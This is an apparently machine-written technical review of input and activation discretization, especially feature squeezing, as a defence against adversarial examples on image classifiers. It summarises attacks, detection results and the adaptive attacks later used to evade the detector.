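# Discretization of inputs and activations as a defence against adversarial examples

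## Background on adversarial examples and discretization

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The most famous case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces it. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. When Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the photograph's pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

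Discretization, one of the simpler defences, replaces a value with a member of a small fixed set, such as redrawing a photograph in four shades of grey instead of 256. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) rounded the pixels of an image and used the result to detect attacks. In *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) rounded both the pixels and the numbers inside the network.

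### What an image classifier computes

A greyscale digital image is a grid of whole numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Eight binary digits, or bits, can represent any of these 256 values, so the image has a bit depth of 8. In general, b bits allow 2^b levels. A colour image holds three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

A classifier takes the whole list of numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes a score for each class in a fixed set, with classes such as "ship" and "plane". A neural network does this in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. The final layer produces one number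 per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these as probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the largest one.

The weights come from training on images with known labels. A loss function measures the network's error on one image as a single number. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the loss is about 0.1 when the network assigns a probability of 90% to the correct label and about 2.3 when it assigns 10%. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases slightly. Training moves every weight a small distance against its slope and repeats this over many images until the loss is low.

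Most results in this field come from three datasets of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The ImageNet classification set contains 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How large a change is

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, since an attacker who may change everything can simply replace the image with another. Researchers mostly use three measures of change. For example, suppose an attacker changes an image of three grey pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 146 and 200. The differences are 3, −4 and 0.

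Suppose two three-pixel images differ by 3, 4 and 0 at their respective pixels. The L∞ distance is the largest single difference, which is 4. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of 3² + 4² + 0², which is 5. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, which is 2. An attacker under an L∞ limit may therefore change every pixel slightly, while an attacker under an L0 limit may change only a few pixels but can turn them from black to white. Carlini and Wagner (2016) designed attacks for all three distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and note that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

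Most work on discretization measures perturbations with the L∞ norm. The perturbation limit, ε, is then the most any one pixel may change, as a fraction of the full range. For example, with ε = 8/255, each pixel can change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

### How an attacker finds the change

Training holds an image x and its correct label y fixed and looks for the weights θ that minimize the loss L(θ, x, y). An attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change δ to the image that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y). The same calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and each pixel. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents the two problems side by side and shows a picture of a pig that a network labels "airliner" after such a change.

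Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, which Goodfellow and colleagues explain by how small changes to many pixels add up. If a unit takes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m, and every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it grows by 7.84. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically change the sum by about 0.3. The combined effect of the chosen shifts grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

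Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) turns this reasoning into an attack with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. If the slopes for the three-pixel image are 0.4, −1.3 and 0.02, an attack with ε = 8/255 changes the pixels to 108, 142 and 208. The third pixel changes by as much as the second, even though its slope is much smaller. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a one-layer classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images and a deeper network mislabel 89.4%.

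FGSM relies on the slopes at the original image still holding at a distance of ε, and in a deep network they often do not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the slopes afresh after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Under an L∞ limit, one step is:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

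The step size α is smaller than ε, and "clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The attack starts at a random point within this limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, with 20 steps for their hardest test. On MNIST, they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs for each image ended at different perturbed images but at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

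Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a particular wrong label, whereas PGD fixes the size of the change and raises the loss as far as it can. The attack minimizes the distance between the new image and the original plus a penalty that reaches zero once the logit of the target class is at least as high as every other. A constant sets the weight of the penalty against the distance. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the penalty dominates the search and the change is bigger than necessary. In their comparison of variants, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search for a good constant, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

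That search treats pixels as continuous numbers, although image files store integers. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the finished image to valid pixel values, and where rounding weakens the attack, they repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time. In an extreme ImageNet case, they forced a wrong label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Such precision takes time to compute, and on one desktop computer Xu and colleagues needed about 225 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with about 0.02 seconds for FGSM.

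### What the attacker knows

All of these procedures need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's architecture and weights. In a white-box attack the attacker has both, as when running FGSM on a network whose weights are public. In a black-box attack the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. One method is to send images to an online classifier, train a substitute model on its outputs, attack the substitute and submit the resulting images to the original. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, though they become somewhat less effective. One of the defended CIFAR-10 networks trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of the attacked images correctly when seven-step PGD used the network's own weights, and 64.2% when it used those of an independently trained copy.

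An attack is static if it ignores the defence and adaptive if the attacker designs it with the defence in mind. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the network but did not know that the operator was rounding the images, so the attacks were white-box and static. They also describe a simple adaptive attack on rounding to black and white. The attacker sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person sees a uniform grey, but rounding turns each 0.49 into black and each 0.51 into white, so the network receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

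The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) now defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and its definition includes adaptive attacks. Older papers often use the term for an attacker who knows the network but nothing about its defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which had undergone some adaptive test.

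### Accuracy and adversarial training

Two scores describe a defended classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated limit. An ordinary MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 99.2% but an accuracy of 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

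The defence that most others compare themselves with is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into the training of an MNIST network and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

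The inner part is the attack and the outer part is ordinary training, so they ran PGD on each training batch and then updated the weights on the altered images. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Accuracy under attack means little unless the attack is named, since these two attacks gave results about ten points apart on the same network.

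### Where a network can be discretized

Rounding can apply to a network's weights, activations or inputs. Engineers first rounded weights and activations to save memory and electricity. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara et al., 2016) describes the one-bit case, a binarized neural network, in which every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. Usually, values of zero or more become +1 and negative values become −1. Simple bit operations then replace most of the arithmetic. The input image is left unchanged, and in the version that *Quantized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Courbariaux et al., 2016) describes, the first layer still receives ordinary 8-bit pixels.

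Training such a network requires a workaround because the sign function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its single jump. Hubara and colleagues keep a full-precision copy of each weight and binarize it whenever the network computes an output. When they compute gradients, they treat the sign function as a straight line between −1 and +1. The zero slope also hinders attackers who rely on gradients. This can produce gradient masking, where a network appears robust only because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Attackers can use a similar workaround called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real defence in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass.

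Inputs are the simplest place to round. Ordinary 8-bit image files already discard detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision. A defender makes the scale coarser. To reduce a pixel from 8 bits to 2, Panda and colleagues divide its value by 64, drop the remainder, multiply by 64 and add 32, so 150 becomes 2, then 128, then 160. Every value from 128 to 191 ends up at 160. This range is the bin, and its ends are the bin boundaries. The four possible results are 32, 96, 160 and 224. Xu and colleagues instead round to the nearest of four evenly spaced levels that include pure black and pure white, so 150 becomes 170.

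Applied to the three-pixel image from before, the rule of Panda and colleagues gives these values:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| After FGSM with ε = 8/255 | 108 | 142 | 208 |
| Original, rounded to 2 bits | 96 | 160 | 224 |
| After FGSM, rounded to 2 bits | 96 | 160 | 224 |

Rounding pixel values can remove an adversarial perturbation, although the perturbation may still push a pixel near a bin boundary into the next bin. Rounding also reduces the number of possible images. Going from 8 bits to 2 bits per pixel cuts the number of combinations for three pixels from 16,777,216 to 64, and for a greyscale image of MNIST's size from 2⁶²⁷² to 2¹⁵⁶⁸.

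The defence is meant to round away small changes to an input before they reach the network. It should also leave an attacker fewer possible inputs to choose from.

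## Feature squeezing and its results against static attacks, 2017

Xu and colleagues rely on rounding to detect adversarial examples, not to repair them. Their system runs the classifier on each image and on a simplified copy, then compares the outputs. An ordinary photograph should produce nearly the same output both times. An adversarial example depends on fine detail that the simplification destroys, so its two outputs should differ sharply. If they do, the system rejects the image. Xu and colleagues call this method feature squeezing and each way of simplifying an image a squeezer. The classifier stays unchanged and needs no retraining.

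Sometimes an operator only needs to reject an adversarial image. "Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" gives the examples of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects such an image, and an online classifier whose operator identifies the client who keeps submitting them.

### From an image to an alarm

The simplest squeezer reduces the bit depth. For a pixel x on a scale from 0 to 1 and a target of i bits, the rule is:

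squeeze(x) = round(x · (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

A pixel value of 150 out of 255 is 0.588 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 4 bits, multiplying by 15 gives 8.82, rounding gives 9, and dividing by 15 gives 0.6, or 153 on the original scale. The 16 levels are 17 steps apart. With 5 bits, the levels are about 8 steps apart, and 150 becomes 148. The result is still between 0 and 1, so the classifier can process it like any other pixel.

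Median smoothing makes neighbouring pixels more alike. A window of 2 by 2 pixels slides over the image, and the median of the four values replaces the pixel in the lower right corner. Of the two middle values, the software takes the larger. If the window holds 100, 101, 102 and 255, the new value is 102. The filter therefore removes a lone white pixel but mostly preserves the edges of objects. Attacks under an L0 limit leave this kind of speckle because they change a few pixels by a large amount.

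For each small patch of the image, non-local means smoothing finds similar patches in a wider surrounding area and replaces the patch with their weighted average. This averaging cancels out noise that is positive as often as it is negative. Xu and colleagues did not use this squeezer on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

The detector then measures how far the classifier's output has moved. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the class probabilities for the original image, and q₁, q₂ and so on are those for the squeezed copy, the score is the L1 distance between the two lists:

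score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …

Suppose the classifier assigns an altered photograph of a panda a probability of 90% for "gibbon" and 10% for "panda", and assigns the squeezed copy 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.7, so the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Identical outputs score 0, and the maximum of 2 occurs when the classifier assigns all probability to one class before squeezing and to another afterwards.

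A defender does not know which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues compute a score for each of several squeezers and keep the largest. Only one squeezer then has to undo the perturbation for the attack to be detected. But an ordinary image also gets its score from the squeezer that damages it most, which makes false alarms more likely.

Setting the threshold requires only unaltered images, and Xu and colleagues chose the value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. The thresholds show how much each squeezer disturbs the classifier's output. For 1-bit rounding on MNIST the threshold was 0.0005, so rounding to black and white left the output almost unchanged on 95% of the digits. For 1-bit rounding on CIFAR-10 it was 1.9997, almost the maximum. Reducing a colour photograph to one bit per channel disrupts the classifier's output so often on clean images that adversarial examples do not stand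 out, and this squeezer alone caught 1.3% of them.

### The 1-bit filter on MNIST

Xu and colleagues give a simple argument for why a one-bit filter works on handwritten digits. The filter turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.30 can raise a pixel from 0.15 to at most 0.45, which still becomes black. The same holds for every pixel in [0, 0.2), and every pixel in [0.8, 1) still becomes white, so the attacker can flip only the greys in between.

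The filter lowered accuracy on clean digits only slightly, from 99.43% to 99.33%. Under FGSM with a limit of about 0.30, it raised accuracy from 54% to 92%. Against the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose largest changes averaged 0.25 to 0.28, it raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The L2 version does not limit the change to any single pixel and moved some by around 0.7. Against this version, the filter restored the correct label for 83% or 66% of the images, depending on the target class. It restored none against the L0 version, which altered only about 5% of the pixels but changed them nearly all the way from black to white or white to black, so they rounded to the wrong value.

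### Eleven attacks on 100 images

In the full test, Xu and colleagues attacked the first 100 images that each classifier labelled correctly, using up to eleven attacks on each image. The classifiers were a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet (a design small enough for phones) for ImageNet.

Three of the attacks, FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and DeepFool, are designed to cause any wrong label. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps and amounts to PGD without the random start. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one to find the nearest wrong answer. The other eight attacks are designed to cause a particular label. They consist of four methods, each run once with the next class in the list as its target and once with the class the classifier rated least likely. The four methods are the three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and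 the Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes the few pixels that most influence the output.

Not every attack ran on every dataset. DeepFool made the MNIST digits unrecognizable, and JSMA needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory available for ImageNet, which left ten attacks on MNIST and nine on ImageNet. All the attacks were white-box and static. Xu and colleagues set the threshold on half of the images and measured detection on the other half. Their best combinations of squeezers gave these results:

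| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 1 bit | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Smoothing | 2×2 median | 2×2 median, non-local means | 2×2 median, non-local means |
| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| Successful adversarial examples detected | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| Failed attempts detected | 20.00% | 22.22% | 25.00% |
| False alarms on clean images | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

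On ImageNet, the false alarm rate exceeded the 5% target because a threshold that fits one half of the images may not fit the other half. Even 5% is high for a service whose users are mostly honest. The CIFAR-10 detector would reject about 490 of every 10,000 ordinary images.

Feature squeezing detects fewer adversarial examples when its threshold is set to raise fewer false alarms. To compare it with MagNet, a detector that Meng and Chen built around a neural network trained to reproduce clean images, Xu and colleagues matched MagNet's false alarm rates of 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. At those rates, feature squeezing detected 78.75% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 61.88% on CIFAR-10, while MagNet detected 95.61% and 50.46%.

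### Which squeezer caught the attacks

Median smoothing accounts for almost all of the detector's CIFAR-10 result. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples detected by each squeezer alone, with its own threshold, and by the combination. The two Carlini-Wagner columns are for attacks aimed at the next class.

| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | All eleven attacks |
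|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 12.5% | 15.0% | 93.6% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| 5-bit rounding | 0.0% | 5.0% | 80.9% | 9.6% | 30.9% |
| 2×2 median | 18.8% | 55.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 83.6% |
| Non-local means | 12.5% | 37.5% | 91.5% | 7.7% | 49.0% |
| Combination | 20.8% | 55.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 84.5% |

The rates correspond to 459 detections out of 543 for the combination and 454 for median smoothing alone, so rounding and non-local means added five detections. In the combination, 5-bit rounding had to exceed a threshold of 1.14, compared with 0.33 when used alone, so it contributed less than its standalone detection rate of 30.9% suggests.

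Rounding looks better on ImageNet, where 3-bit rounding alone caught 75.1% of the adversarial examples, compared with 81.6% for median smoothing. The best combination used 5-bit rounding, which caught 60.6% alone, with median smoothing and non-local means. It detected 19 more of the 434 examples than median smoothing did, ten of them from BIM. Five-bit rounding alone detected only one of the 45 BIM examples, so non-local means must account for nearly all of the gain on BIM. MNIST is the only dataset of the three where rounding was the best single squeezer. One-bit rounding caught 90.3% of the examples, the 2×2 median caught 86.8%, and the two together caught 98.2%.

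The overall rates also depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 are versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the combination caught 299 of those 301 examples. It caught 10 of 48 FGSM examples and 22 of 40 BIM examples, or 36% of the two together. On ImageNet it caught 43.4% of the FGSM examples and 64.4% of the BIM examples. A test with more gradient-sign attacks and fewer Carlini-Wagner attacks would have produced a much lower overall rate. The rates for individual attacks are also rough because each attack had so few images. For example, 10 out of 48 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

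Oddly, the attacks that need the least computation, FGSM and BIM, were the hardest to detect. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because they make larger changes than the newer attacks, while feature squeezing suits small ones. This explanation fits FGSM, which changed CIFAR-10 pixels by 0.016, or about 4/255. It fits BIM less well, because BIM changed pixels by at most 0.008, less than the 0.012 to 0.014 of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, and its total L2 distance was smaller too. Yet the detector missed nearly half of the BIM examples and almost none of the Carlini-Wagner ones. Xu and colleagues leave the question to future research.

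A short note of May 2017, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, had already reported that median smoothing works well against the Carlini-Wagner attacks. It tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the 2×2 median as the only squeezer. The attacks reached their target label almost every time without smoothing, but less than 6% of the time with it. The note attributes this to the attacks changing an image as little as possible, which leaves little for a squeezer to remove.

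Smoothing sometimes defeated a targeted attack without restoring the correct label. For the targeted L2 attack on CIFAR-10, 3.3% of the smoothed images received the attacker's label, 67.2% received the correct label, and the rest received another wrong label. Much of this error comes from the classifier itself, which labelled only 73.0% of clean smoothed images correctly. Used alone as a detector, the median filter was right 87.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but raised false alarms on 20.27% of clean images. In this note, Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy and set no limit on false alarms.

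### Later tests by other groups

Stronger perturbations defeat the detector even when the attacker knows nothing about it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues retested eight detectors on new classifiers in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021). For feature squeezing, they used the same kinds of squeezers as in 2017, with 1-bit rounding for MNIST and 5-bit rounding for colour images, and set the false alarm rate to about 5%. Across their white-box attacks, it detected an average of 94.6% of the adversarial examples on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 28.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

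Perturbation size explains much of the gap from the 84.5% detection rate of 2017. Xu and colleagues ran BIM on CIFAR-10 with changes of about 2/255. At 8/255, the limit Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, Aldahdooh and colleagues found that feature squeezing detected 8.7% of BIM examples and 8.2% of PGD examples. At 16/255 it detected 0.2% of PGD examples, a smaller share than the 5.07% of clean images it wrongly flagged. When a perturbation survives squeezing, the model gives the same confident wrong answer before and after, so the detection score stays near zero.

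Feature squeezing's detection rate for a given attack may not hold for a different classifier or choice of squeezers. *KoALA* (2025), a paper on another detector, reports that on CIFAR-10, at a small perturbation of 2/255, feature squeezing detected 100% of PGD examples, 5% of FGSM examples and 14% of Carlini-Wagner examples. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found a high detection rate for Carlini-Wagner.

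Feature squeezing remains a common baseline. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compared it with their own detector. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing correctly distinguished clean from attacked images 86.0% of the time for the Carlini-Wagner attack, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Squeezers without the detector

A defender could also skip the comparison, squeeze every image and accept whatever label the classifier then gives. Panda and colleagues later took up bit-depth reduction in this simpler role. Xu and colleagues measured what it achieves against an attacker who does not expect it. The table shows the accuracy of their colour-image classifiers with and without 4-bit rounding, again with the next class as the target of the Carlini-Wagner attacks:

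| | CIFAR-10, no rounding | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ImageNet, no rounding | ImageNet, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.84% | 93.11% | 69.70% | 68.00% |
| FGSM | 15% | 21% | 1% | 5% |
| BIM | 8% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0% | 69% | 0% | 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0% | 84% | 10% | 84% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 38% |

Rounding to 4 bits lowers accuracy on clean images by less than two points and restores the correct label for most of the L2 and L∞ Carlini-Wagner examples. It does almost nothing against FGSM on ImageNet, although FGSM changed each pixel by only about 2/255 and the rounding levels are 17/255 apart. Rounding to 5 bits lowers clean accuracy less but is weaker against attacks, with an average accuracy over all attacks of 20.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.8% for 4 bits. Xu and colleagues did not consider these results good enough for a standalone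 defence, even before accounting for attackers who adapt to it.

Combining rounding with adversarial training improved accuracy, but only on MNIST. A defender can use both because a squeezer changes the image and adversarial training changes the network. Xu and colleagues tested the 1-bit filter, adversarial training at ε = 0.3, and the two together on all 10,000 test digits. Against FGSM at ε = 0.3, the filter on an ordinary network reached 93.03% accuracy, slightly above the 92.38% of a network trained on FGSM examples. The filter also required almost no computation.

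Training on PGD examples was stronger, and it beat the filter at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. At ε = 0.4, beyond the limit used in training, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 14.84%, while the filter alone kept 87.60% and the combination reached 94.21%. This drop shows that adversarial training depends closely on its chosen limit. The filter's high accuracy was measured against an attacker who computed the perturbations without taking the filter into account.

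Xu and colleagues advise against relying on a single squeezer. Their example is the grey image of 0.49 and 0.51 pixels, which the 1-bit filter turns into a picture of the attacker's choice. Without the rounding, the classifier would not have been fooled into seeing that picture. The full detector would easily catch this attack, because the classifier's outputs for a grey square and a clear digit are very different. To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels in nearly the same way before and after squeezing. Xu and colleagues expected this to be much harder, but He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, produced such images for an early version of the detector within months of its release.

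## Adaptive attacks on feature squeezing and the authors' reply, 2017 to 2018

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues asked whether several weak defences can combine into a strong one. Feature squeezing was a natural test case because Xu and colleagues had chosen squeezers that complement each other, with rounding meant for small changes to many pixels and median smoothing for large changes to a few.

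The attacker in these tests knows the network, its weights, the squeezers and the detection threshold. From each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, He and colleagues drew 100 random test images and dropped those the classifier already got wrong. They then used a Carlini-Wagner-type L2 attack to look for a small change that would produce any wrong label. Without a defence, the average L2 change was 1.38 on MNIST and 0.214 on CIFAR-10, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, these changes would shift every MNIST pixel by about 13/255 and every CIFAR-10 colour value by about 1/255.

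### Searching past the rounding

A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so rounding gives the optimizer no useful gradient. He et al. therefore computed gradients on the network without rounding. After each optimization step, they rounded the image and checked whether the network misclassified the result. If it did, they saved the image. They repeated the search from several random starting points near the original and kept the saved image with the smallest change.

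Nothing in this procedure pushes an image towards surviving the rounding. It relies on the optimizer passing through such images by chance, and He and colleagues say that success is not guaranteed in general. It still succeeded on every MNIST image at every bit depth except 2 bits, where it reached 99%:

| Bits per pixel (MNIST) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (no rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
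| Average L2 change | 3.86 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.38 |

Rounding to 1 bit nearly tripled the change the attacker needed, but rounding to 3 bits or more made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues attacked 3-bit rounding and again succeeded on every image. The average change rose from 0.214 to 0.945, or about 4/255 per value, which they describe as imperceptible.

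They also tried searching only among images that are already rounded. The program assigns each pixel a probability for every permitted level, then draws a complete image from these probabilities. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax lets gradients flow back through the draw, so the optimizer can raise the probability of levels that help to fool the network. Rounding therefore leaves the drawn images unchanged.

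This search also succeeded on every image, but with larger changes. The average change was 7.48 for 1-bit MNIST, where rounding the clean digits alone changes them by 2.56. For 3-bit CIFAR-10 it was 2.32, barely more than the 2.27 caused by rounding alone. The method gives a poor estimate of the smallest possible change. At 7 bits on MNIST, its images differed from the originals by 5.63 on average, compared with 1.33 for the simpler search. He and colleagues suggest using it against defences where finding a suitable image by chance fails.

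### Defeating the whole detector

Median smoothing was easier to attack. A median filter outputs one of the pixels it receives, so gradients can pass through it to that pixel. He et al. treated the filter as part of the model and attacked both together. They needed a change of 1.29 for a 3×3 filter on MNIST and 0.205 for a 2×2 filter on CIFAR-10, both slightly smaller than with no defence. With a 5×5 filter on MNIST, the change needed fell to 0.612, perhaps because such heavy smoothing damages the digits.

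This reverses the ranking of the squeezers in the static tests on CIFAR-10, where median smoothing accounted for nearly all of the defence's effect. An attacker who knows about the squeezers can overcome smoothing without making larger changes to the input, but needs larger changes to overcome coarse rounding.

The early detector compared the network's outputs for the original image, a rounded copy and a smoothed copy. Its score was the largest L1 distance between any two of these outputs. To beat it, He and colleagues ran two copies of the network side by side, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and gave the optimizer equally weighted gradients from both. They left the rounded copy out of the gradients but included it when computing the score. They kept an image only if the network mislabelled it and its score was below 0.3076, the threshold at which Xu and colleagues had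 obtained their best accuracy on MNIST.

The attack evaded the detector for every image:

| | Average L2 change | Without a defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit rounding | 3.86 | 1.38 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, detector with 1-bit rounding and 2×2 median | 4.76 | 1.38 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding | 0.945 | 0.214 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, detector with 3-bit rounding and 2×2 median | 0.601 | 0.214 | 2.8 |

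The CIFAR-10 figures look odd, since the full detector should be at least as hard to beat as rounding alone. An image with a low score gets nearly the same output in all three versions, so the network will usually mislabel its rounded copy too. The search against rounding alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, so these averages are best read as upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

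The successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 had an average detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean photographs, so on average the detector rated the attacked images less suspicious.

He et al. found a similar result when they combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10. Fooling all three at once raised the average change to the image only from 0.11 to 0.18, partly because examples made to fool one detector often fooled another, at rates from 18% to 96% depending on the pair.

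### The reply of Xu and colleagues

Xu et al. replied in the version of their paper published at a security conference in February 2018. He et al. had shared their attack code, and Xu et al. ran it on MNIST against their own newer detector, using the same 100 digits as in their static tests. The newer detector's threshold was 0.0029, about a hundredth of the 0.3076 that He et al. had to stay below.

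The attack now succeeded on 68% of the digits when any wrong label counted as success. It succeeded on 44% when the target was the next class and on 24% when the target was the least likely class. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop from 100% to the lower threshold and to their different MNIST network. They also report that the attack took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary L2 attack.

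Xu and colleagues mainly objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount. In the successful examples, the largest change to a pixel averaged between 0.79 and 0.89, close to turning black into white, and some of the digits looked obviously altered. They therefore clipped every change in the finished images to a limit. At 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack's success rate fell to 1% when any wrong label counted and to 0% for both targets.

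They also proposed a countermeasure. The attack needs to know exactly how the squeezer works, so the operator can make the squeezer unpredictable. Instead of splitting black from white at 0.5, they drew the cut-off from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. About two thirds of such cut-offs lie between 0.44 and 0.56. An attacker can respond by searching for an image that works at several cut-offs, and Xu and colleagues tried this with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The success rates on MNIST were:

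| | Any wrong label | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed cut-off, changes clipped to 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cut-off | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cut-off, attack aimed at three cut-offs | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Aiming at three cut-offs restored much of the attack's lost success. For the least likely class, it did slightly better against the random cut-off than the original attack had done against the fixed one, so the original attack was probably not the strongest available. However, it also changed the images more. The largest change to a pixel now averaged 0.89 to 0.96, and Xu and colleagues found many of the resulting images unrecognizable or suspicious.

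### How far the reply holds

The clipping test is weak evidence of how an attack designed for the L∞ limit of 0.3 would perform. The attack of He and colleagues minimizes L2 distance, so it can change a few pixels a great deal. Suppose it fools the classifier by raising ten black pixels to 0.8. Clipping brings them down to 0.3, the 1-bit filter turns them black again, and the attack fails. An attack designed for the limit would clip after every step, as PGD does, and concentrate on the grey pixels that can still cross the cut-off.

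Such an attack might also have failed, because few MNIST pixels are grey enough for a change of 0.3 to move them past 0.5. But Xu and colleagues did not report one, so their figure of 1% does not measure robustness at 0.3.

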